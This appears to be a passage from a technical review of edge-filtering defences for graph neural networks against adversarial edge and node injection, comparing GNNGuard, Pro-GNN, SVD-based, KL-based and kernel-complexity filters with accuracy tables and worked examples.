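An attacker who sees only part of the graph can also do almost as much damage. SEGIA normally uses a sample of the nodes within a few steps of its targets. On arXiv with GNNGuard, sampling gave a misclassification rate of 73.5%, compared with 76.3% without it, and cut the running time from 2,390 seconds to 676.

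JANUS and the attack by Liu and colleagues both depend on the defended model's responses to many trial changes. A defender could make these attacks harder by limiting queries or watching for repeated changes around the same node. Neither measure would help against an attacker who works on a separate model, as in the attack by Chen and colleagues. That attacker mainly needs the features and edges of existing nodes, which are public in a citation graph but may be private in a payment network.

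### What the filter costs the attacker

A filter could still be worthwhile if it forces attackers to use weaker edges or more of them. There is some sign of this in the edges that defeated GNNGuard and GCN-SVD, which joined nodes of the same class more often than those used against an undefended GCN. In Zhu and colleagues' simplified model of a homophilic graph, a new neighbour of the target's own class does no harm, so relying more on such edges should weaken the attack somewhat.

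But any such disadvantage to the attacker has to outweigh the damage the filter does by itself, and for GCN-SVD it clearly didn't. Among all seven defences, those with higher clean accuracy also tended to be more robust, so there is no sign that a defence gains protection by sacrificing accuracy. GCN-Jaccard also doesn't seem to have forced its attackers to use edges between nodes of the same class, the restriction its designers relied on.

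GNNGuard might have made the attack too difficult on the two Amazon graphs, where SEGIA's rates were low. With adversarial training instead of GNNGuard, the rates were about three times as high, at 29.7% on Amazon-Computers and 17.7% on Amazon-Photo. Without results for an undefended or unattacked model, the comparison can't separate the filter's effect from ordinary differences between the models. Graph density must also matter, because GNNGuard failed against the same attack on sparser graphs.

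Planning an attack around the filter takes a modest amount of time, mostly spent once. Experts needed half an hour to develop a first attack on GCN-Jaccard and three days for one on GCN-SVD, and anyone can reuse the result. A filter may therefore deter a spammer who buys a few hundred random links but have little effect on someone who downloads published code.

### Edges that are too similar

The filters discussed so far delete edges whose endpoints are too different. SimGuard, a defence from 2025, assumes that excessive similarity can also be a sign of tampering. It addresses backdoor attacks, in which the attacker plants a pattern of nodes during training so that the model later assigns any node connected to this pattern to a class the attacker chose.

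The same idea would catch some of the injected nodes described above. If the attacker copies a paper with 20 words and adds ten others, the cosine between the copy and the original is 0.82. Kato and colleagues measured an average of 0.167 for true edges on Cora, so such an edge would stand out as unusually similar. SEGIA also rewards similarity with no upper limit, although it works best when that reward is moderate.

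An attacker who knows that the filter has an upper threshold as well as a lower one can give injected edges scores between the two. GNNGuard's cut-off of 0.1 is well below the average score for true edges on Cora, so an injected edge doesn't need an unusual score to pass. Backdoor patterns may be easier to catch because they have to resemble each other for the model to learn them, whereas the nodes in an ordinary injection attack can all be different.

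The JANUS paper comes closest to testing whether injected nodes can look ordinary. Zhang and colleagues ran an isolation forest, a standard algorithm for finding outliers, on the nodes of the attacked Products graph. Its AUC was 0.90 for nodes injected by TDGIA with the homophily constraint, so resembling their neighbours had not made those nodes look normal. For nodes injected by JANUS, the AUC was 0.48, no better than guessing.

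However, this test may miss a new node that closely resembles a real one. The penalty on a new node's features, as defined, is the squared distance to the closest of several real nodes near the target. An exact copy of one of those nodes would have no penalty, and an isolation forest would rate the copy no more unusual than the original. A search for near-duplicates might do better, but with more false alarms where real neighbours are often alike. For example, true edges on Amazon-Computers have much higher cosine similarities than those on Cora, so an upper threshold that suited Cora could delete many genuine links between similar products.

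## Whether combining or replacing the scores does better

An attacker who knows which score a filter uses can look for harmful edges that the filter will keep. A defender can respond by combining several scores, so that an edge has to look plausible in more than one way, or by replacing these plausibility scores with a measure of how much each edge affects the model.

### When several tests help

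Suppose each of three tests misses 10% of injected edges and wrongly flags 10% of true ones. If their errors are independent, a filter that deletes every edge flagged by at least two tests would miss 2.8% of injected edges and delete 2.8% of true ones. Deleting every edge flagged by at least one test would miss 0.1% of injected edges but delete 27% of true ones.

The three classic scores are far from independent. An edge within a community tends to join papers that share words and neighbours, fit the same low-rank pattern and have similar embeddings, so it can pass all three tests even if it is false. A false edge to a hub with similar features can also pass, and a genuine citation between distant fields can fail all three. If the same 10% of injected edges pass each test, combining the tests catches no more injected edges than using just one.

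An attacker can also choose edges that pass both Jaccard tests. By the rough count used earlier, about 510 papers from other classes in the main part of Cora share a word with a given target. If shared words were unrelated to citations, about 210 citations would link two of those 510 papers. Connecting the target to both ends of one such citation creates a triangle, so the two papers joined by each false edge share a word and a neighbour. A filter that deletes edges with a score of 0 on either test would keep both false edges.

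Combining tests that fail on different edges is more promising. Xu and colleagues added a link predictor and a generative model, which can recognise isolated false edges, to their outlier test for larger clusters of false edges. The combination had an AUC above 0.8 against four attacks when the attack type was not specified, and about 0.85 when it was.

Xu and colleagues also report that an attacker with full knowledge of the detector rarely succeeded. They assume that the attacker cannot change features, and they designed both the defence and the attack on it, so an independent test would be more convincing.

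### What Pro-GNN adds together

Pro-GNN, the defence from *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks*, learns a new matrix S of edge weights between 0 and 1 while it trains a GCN with parameters θ:

$$\min_{S,\theta}\;\|A-S\|_F^2+\alpha\|S\|_1+\beta\|S\|_*+\lambda\,\mathrm{tr}(X^{\top}\hat L X)+\gamma\,\mathcal L_{\text{GNN}}(\theta,S,X,y)$$

A is the attacked adjacency matrix, and the Greek letters in front of the terms set their strength.

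- **Closeness.** The sum of squared differences between A and S keeps the new graph close to the given one. Deleting an edge costs 2, because it changes two entries.
- **Sparsity.** The sum of all the weights in S makes every edge pay for its weight at the same rate.
- **Low rank.** This term is the sum of S's singular values. A lone edge between two otherwise unconnected nodes adds 2 to it. The ten edges of a fully connected group of five add 8 together, or 0.8 each, and the 100 edges of a hub with 100 neighbours add 20, or 0.2 each.
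- **Feature smoothness.** L̂ is the normalised Laplacian of S. The term multiplies each edge's weight by the squared distance between its endpoints' features, after dividing each feature vector by the square root of its node's degree.
- **Classification loss.** The GCN's errors on the labelled nodes also influence which edges keep their weight.

The method adds the penalties together, so an edge doesn't have to pass any particular test. Without the low-rank and classification terms, and with the degrees held fixed, the best weight for an existing edge is 1 − α/2 − λδ²/4, or 0 if that is negative, where δ is the distance between the two nodes' scaled features. An edge between very similar nodes therefore gets a higher weight from these terms, and can stay in the graph even if it fits the graph's large patterns poorly.

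The low-rank term also has to be strong enough. With only closeness and low rank, and no limits on the entries, the solution subtracts β/2 from every singular value of A and stops at zero. In the ten-node graph with the false edge u–v, this gives the following weights:

| β | u–v (injected) | u–a1 | a1–a2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| 2 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.58 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.49 |

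At β = 1, the false edge keeps more weight than any true one. A weak penalty mostly shrinks the two large patterns, which support the true edges more than the false one. Only a stronger penalty removes enough of the third pattern, which comes mostly from the attack.

Pro-GNN solves the full problem by alternating between updating S and updating the GCN. Each update of S takes a gradient step, shrinks the singular values and then the entries, and clips the entries to between 0 and 1.

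When the Pro-GNN terms for sparsity, low rank, smoothness and classification were each tested alone, the low-rank term helped most. Adding smoothness to the other terms made little difference on Cora when Metattack had changed 5% of the edges (82.3% accuracy with it, 82.8% without), but it raised accuracy from 56.5% to 69.7% when 25% had been changed. On Pubmed, adding smoothness made almost no difference at any attack budget.

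Learning the graph and the model together helped mainly when the attack was weak. *Graph Structure Learning for Robust Graph Neural Networks* compared Pro-GNN on Cora with a two-stage version that cleans the graph first and then trains the model. On the clean graph, the joint version scored 83.0% and the two-stage version 73.3%. At an attack budget of 25%, the two-stage version scored slightly higher, at 70.6% against 69.7%.

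None of these experiments used an attacker who knew about Pro-GNN. Mujkanovic and colleagues later found it hard to design an adaptive attack on Pro-GNN, but it was not one of the two defences that kept an advantage in their tests.

### Filtering by features before truncation

Jin, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Improved defense method for graph convolutional network based on singular value decomposition*, combined the scores more simply, by pruning edges with a feature threshold and then applying truncated SVD. Their comparison does not include the feature filter alone, but the Pro-GNN paper's does. Most of their figures for other defences under Metattack match those in the Pro-GNN paper, so the two sets of results can reasonably be compared. The table gives accuracy in percent.

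| Graph, budget | No defence | Feature filter | Truncated SVD | Features, then SVD | Pro-GNN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora, 5% | 76.6 | 79.1 | 78.4 | 78.5 | 82.3 |
| Cora, 15% | 65.1 | 71.0 | 66.7 | 73.7 | 76.4 |
| Cora, 25% | 47.5 | 60.8 | 52.1 | 57.1 | 69.7 |
| Citeseer, 25% | 56.9 | 59.9 | 57.2 | 60.3 | 69.0 |
| Pubmed, 5% | 83.1 | 86.4 | 83.4 | 82.2 | 87.2 |
| Pubmed, 25% | 75.5 | 83.7 | 82.7 | 82.7 | 86.8 |

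Running both filters in turn beat the feature filter alone by 2.7 points on Cora at a 15% budget, but did worse at 5% and 25%. It also did worse on Pubmed at both budgets shown, probably because truncation removed more useful structure there than false edges that the feature filter had missed.

A model that ignores the graph scored 62.1% on Cora, 63.8% on Citeseer and 84.1% on Pubmed in the Pro-GNN experiments. At a budget of 25%, only Pro-GNN beat that model on any of the three graphs. The two filters did not, whether used alone or together.

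The two-step method is also sensitive to its settings. With a rank of 10 on Cora, raising the feature threshold from 0 to 0.05 added about two points on both the clean and the attacked graph, but raising it further to 0.10 more than cancelled the gain. (The table of settings seems to have the labels for the two graphs swapped, because they contradict the main results.) The comparison used the attacks Metattack and DICE, neither of which takes the defence into account.

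### Five scores in one framework

Gu and colleagues' framework treats scores mainly as interchangeable parts. A "scorer" rates the edges, a "judge" selects the worst by a threshold or a fixed percentage, and a "filter" restores some of them to avoid isolated nodes or keep the graph connected. They tried feature Jaccard, feature cosine, the value in the truncated SVD, and two scores that need a model's predictions.

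Neighbourhood entropy measures how mixed the features and labels around a node are. An edge's score depends on how much this changes at its two endpoints when the edge is removed. The other score uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

$$S_{uv}=-\mathrm{KL}(\hat y_u\,\|\,\hat y_v)-\mathrm{KL}(\hat y_v\,\|\,\hat y_u)$$

ŷ_u holds the class probabilities that a GCN predicts for node u. With two classes, an edge between nodes with predictions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.8, 0.2) scores −0.08. If the second node has (0.1, 0.9) instead, the edge scores −3.5. Gu and colleagues add the same comparison for the raw features, so that the score doesn't depend entirely on the predictions.

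Like embeddings trained on labels, this score is least reliable for nodes the attack has already caused the model to misclassify. Gu and colleagues try to limit the problem by deleting a few edges at a time and retraining.

The next table shows accuracy on Cora-ML under Metattack. Both Jaccard versions delete a fixed percentage of the edges, while the KL version uses a threshold.

| Budget | No filter | Jaccard, no isolated nodes | Jaccard, graph stays connected | KL, no isolated nodes |
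|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 86.2 | 84.9 | 85.9 | 86.1 |
| 10% | 74.0 | 78.7 | 74.1 | 83.8 |
| 25% | 56.2 | 67.2 | 57.8 | 73.9 |

The KL score did much better than word overlap, but Gu and colleagues had set its threshold for this dataset. They advise against a fixed threshold for KL in practice because the scores are distributed differently on other graphs.

Keeping the graph connected cancelled most of the benefit of the Jaccard filter. The rule that keeps it connected may also retain the wrong edges. As the paper describes it, the rule gives each suspicious edge a weight of one plus its score, then keeps the connecting tree with the lowest total weight. If either of two suspicious edges could connect the graph, the rule would therefore keep the one with the lower score, the less plausible one.

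Gu and colleagues tested the framework against DICE and three gradient-based attacks, but not against an attacker who knew which score it used.

### Scoring an edge by its effect on complexity

Jia and colleagues argue that plausibility scores don't explain why removing an edge should improve a model's predictions. Their kernel-complexity score is based on a theoretical limit on a GNN's test error. The method works as follows:

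1. It averages each node's features with its neighbours' features, as a GCN layer does, and scales the result to a vector x̃ᵢ of length 1.
2. It groups these vectors into clusters and uses the cluster numbers as provisional labels ŷ, so it needs no real labels.
3. It compares every pair of nodes in a matrix H and calculates the graph's complexity C:

$$H_{ij}=\frac{\tilde x_i^{\top}\tilde x_j\,\big(\pi-\arccos(\tilde x_i^{\top}\tilde x_j)\big)}{2\pi},\qquad C=\frac{2}{N}\,\hat y^{\top}H^{-1}\hat y$$

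4. For each edge, it removes the edge, repeats the averaging, recalculates H and C with the same provisional labels, and takes the absolute change in C as the edge's score.
5. It deletes the edges with the highest scores.

N is the number of nodes. Complexity is low when nodes with similar averaged features have the same label. For two nodes whose vectors have a cosine similarity of 0.5, C is 3 if both labels are 1, and 6 if the labels are 1 and −1. If the vectors are perpendicular, C is 4 for either pair of labels.

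Because the score is the absolute change in C, it doesn't show whether an edge is helpful or harmful. Suppose removing an edge lowers the cosine from 0.5 to 0. If the labels agree, removal raises C from 3 to 4, so the edge was helpful and scores 1. If they differ, removal lowers C from 6 to 4, so the edge was harmful and scores 2. The harmful edge scores higher here, but a very helpful edge can outrank a mildly harmful one.

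The theory doesn't justify deleting edges with high scores. Jia and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the test error after an edge is removed is at most √C plus the square root of the edge's score, plus a small term that shrinks as the graph grows. The guarantee therefore weakens as the score rises. They acknowledge that the score doesn't indicate the direction of an edge's effect, and that high-scoring edges in a clean graph need not be harmful. They justify deleting these edges empirically, because attacks tend to add edges with a large effect.

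Jia and colleagues tested this directly with a pruning experiment. On Cora and Pubmed, Metattack shifted the scores upwards and created more very high ones. The researchers then deleted between 0% and 95% of the edges in three orders. Deleting the highest-scoring edges first improved or preserved accuracy, deleting the lowest-scoring ones first reduced it substantially, and random deletion fell in between. The random order is a valuable control because it separates the value of the ranking from the effect of having fewer edges.

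In the main comparison, the share of edges to delete, from 10% to 90%, was chosen by validation accuracy. The table shows percentage accuracy after Metattack with a 25% budget.

| Graph | No defence | Feature filter | Truncated SVD | Pro-GNN | Kernel complexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 53.1 | 75.3 | 61.9 | 63.4 | 83.0 |
| Citeseer | 57.6 | 70.1 | 66.3 | 66.3 | 71.9 |
| Pubmed | 46.1 | 84.2 | 82.8 | 72.1 | 86.5 |
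| Polblogs | 63.1 | – | 81.3 | 65.2 | 82.7 |

The new score came first on all four graphs, though its lead over the best older filter was under three points everywhere except Cora. Tests with different numbers of clusters gave 79.9% to 81.3% on Cora, so the 83.0% result may be slightly optimistic. The new score also lost little accuracy on clean graphs. On Pubmed, the whole process, including training, took 6.4 seconds, compared with 3.5 for the feature filter and 7,340 for Pro-GNN.

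On Cora at the same budget, Pro-GNN beat the feature filter by nine points in its own paper but trailed it by twelve in this comparison. Settings such as the feature threshold may explain part of the reversal. The reversal is still a reason to be cautious about rankings published by the designers of one of the ranked methods.

Jia and colleagues did not test an attacker who knew the influence score. It should be harder to evade than word overlap, because an edge with little effect on the model should do little harm. But the method removes edges one at a time, and removing one false edge can have little effect while others remain.

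In the ten-node graph, suppose u's new vector is a plain average over itself and its neighbours. With one false edge, group B supplies 17% of the average. Removing the false edge lowers this to 0%, while removing a true edge at u raises it only to 20%. With five false edges, group B supplies 50%. Removing a false edge lowers this to 44%, and removing a true one raises it to 56%. These two changes are the same size, so a score that ignores direction can barely distinguish them. The actual score depends on the entire matrix H, so it won't follow these percentages exactly. An attacker can calculate it from just the graph and the features.

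### The Spade score

*Pruning Graphs by Adversarial Robustness Evaluation to Strengthen GNN Defenses* uses the Spade score to compare the original graph with the one it builds from a trained GNN's hidden vectors. The score is based on patterns that vary a lot across the edges of the original graph but little across those of the new one. These are the leading eigenvectors v₁, …, v_s of L_Y⁺L_X, where L_X and L_Y are the Laplacians of the original and new graphs and ⁺ marks a pseudoinverse. An edge p–q scores

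$$\mathrm{Spade}(p,q)=\sum_{k=1}^{s}\zeta_k\big(v_k(p)-v_k(q)\big)^2$$

where ζₖ is the eigenvalue of pattern k. A high score means that the original graph connects p and q although these patterns place them far apart.

In the experiment, deleting the highest-scoring 20% of Citeseer's edges lowered a GCN's clean accuracy from 68.4% to 66.2%. The attack then connected correctly classified papers to the most similar paper of another class, with similarity measured in the hidden layer of a GCN trained on the original graph.

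| False edges added | Original graph | Pruned graph |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 68.4 | 66.2 |
| 5% | 67.6 | 66.3 |
| 10% | 67.0 | 65.9 |
| About 15% | 66.2 | 66.3 |

The attack barely reduced accuracy on the pruned graph, but only because pruning had already caused most of the loss. Accuracy was lower than on the unpruned graph until the attack reached its maximum of 678 edges, where it was 0.1 points higher, or about one paper in a test set of 1,000.

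The attack also added its edges after the pruning, so the filter could not delete them. At most, the results suggest that a GCN trained on fewer edges depends less on neighbouring nodes. The experiment didn't include a comparison with random deletion of 20% of the edges, which would show whether the choice of edges mattered. The attacker knew about the original GCN but not the filter.

### Missing tests

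Some recent work considers an informed attacker, but only for learned detectors, not for combinations of the classic scores. *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* includes adaptive attacks on Cora and compares its autoencoder with adversarial training. *Let Prompts Bridge Defense Knowledge* considers an attacker who has the edge detector, the prompts that guide it and the final classifier. In both cases, the method's own designers ran the tests. In the comparison by Jia and colleagues, the autoencoder scored only 56.2% on Cora under ordinary Metattack, about three points above an undefended GCN.

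No published study appears to report recall and precision for neighbourhood overlap, low-rank residuals and embedding similarity on the same attacked graphs. Kohli and Sikdar compared the feature filter with truncated SVD, but measured only classification performance.

The closest comparison is *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025), which tested twelve ways of scoring edges, including SVD, cosine similarity and GNNGuard, but not feature Jaccard. Its own learned scorer, LEO, did best overall, with an average rank between 1.0 and 2.8 depending on the attack.

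That study measured AUC, which doesn't show how many true edges a filter would delete. If the scores of true and injected edges follow normal distributions with equal spread, then at an AUC of 0.8, a threshold that catches 80% of the injected edges also deletes 36% of the true ones. With an attack budget of 5%, only about 10% of the deleted edges would be injected ones. An AUC of 0.9 would raise that share to about 19%.
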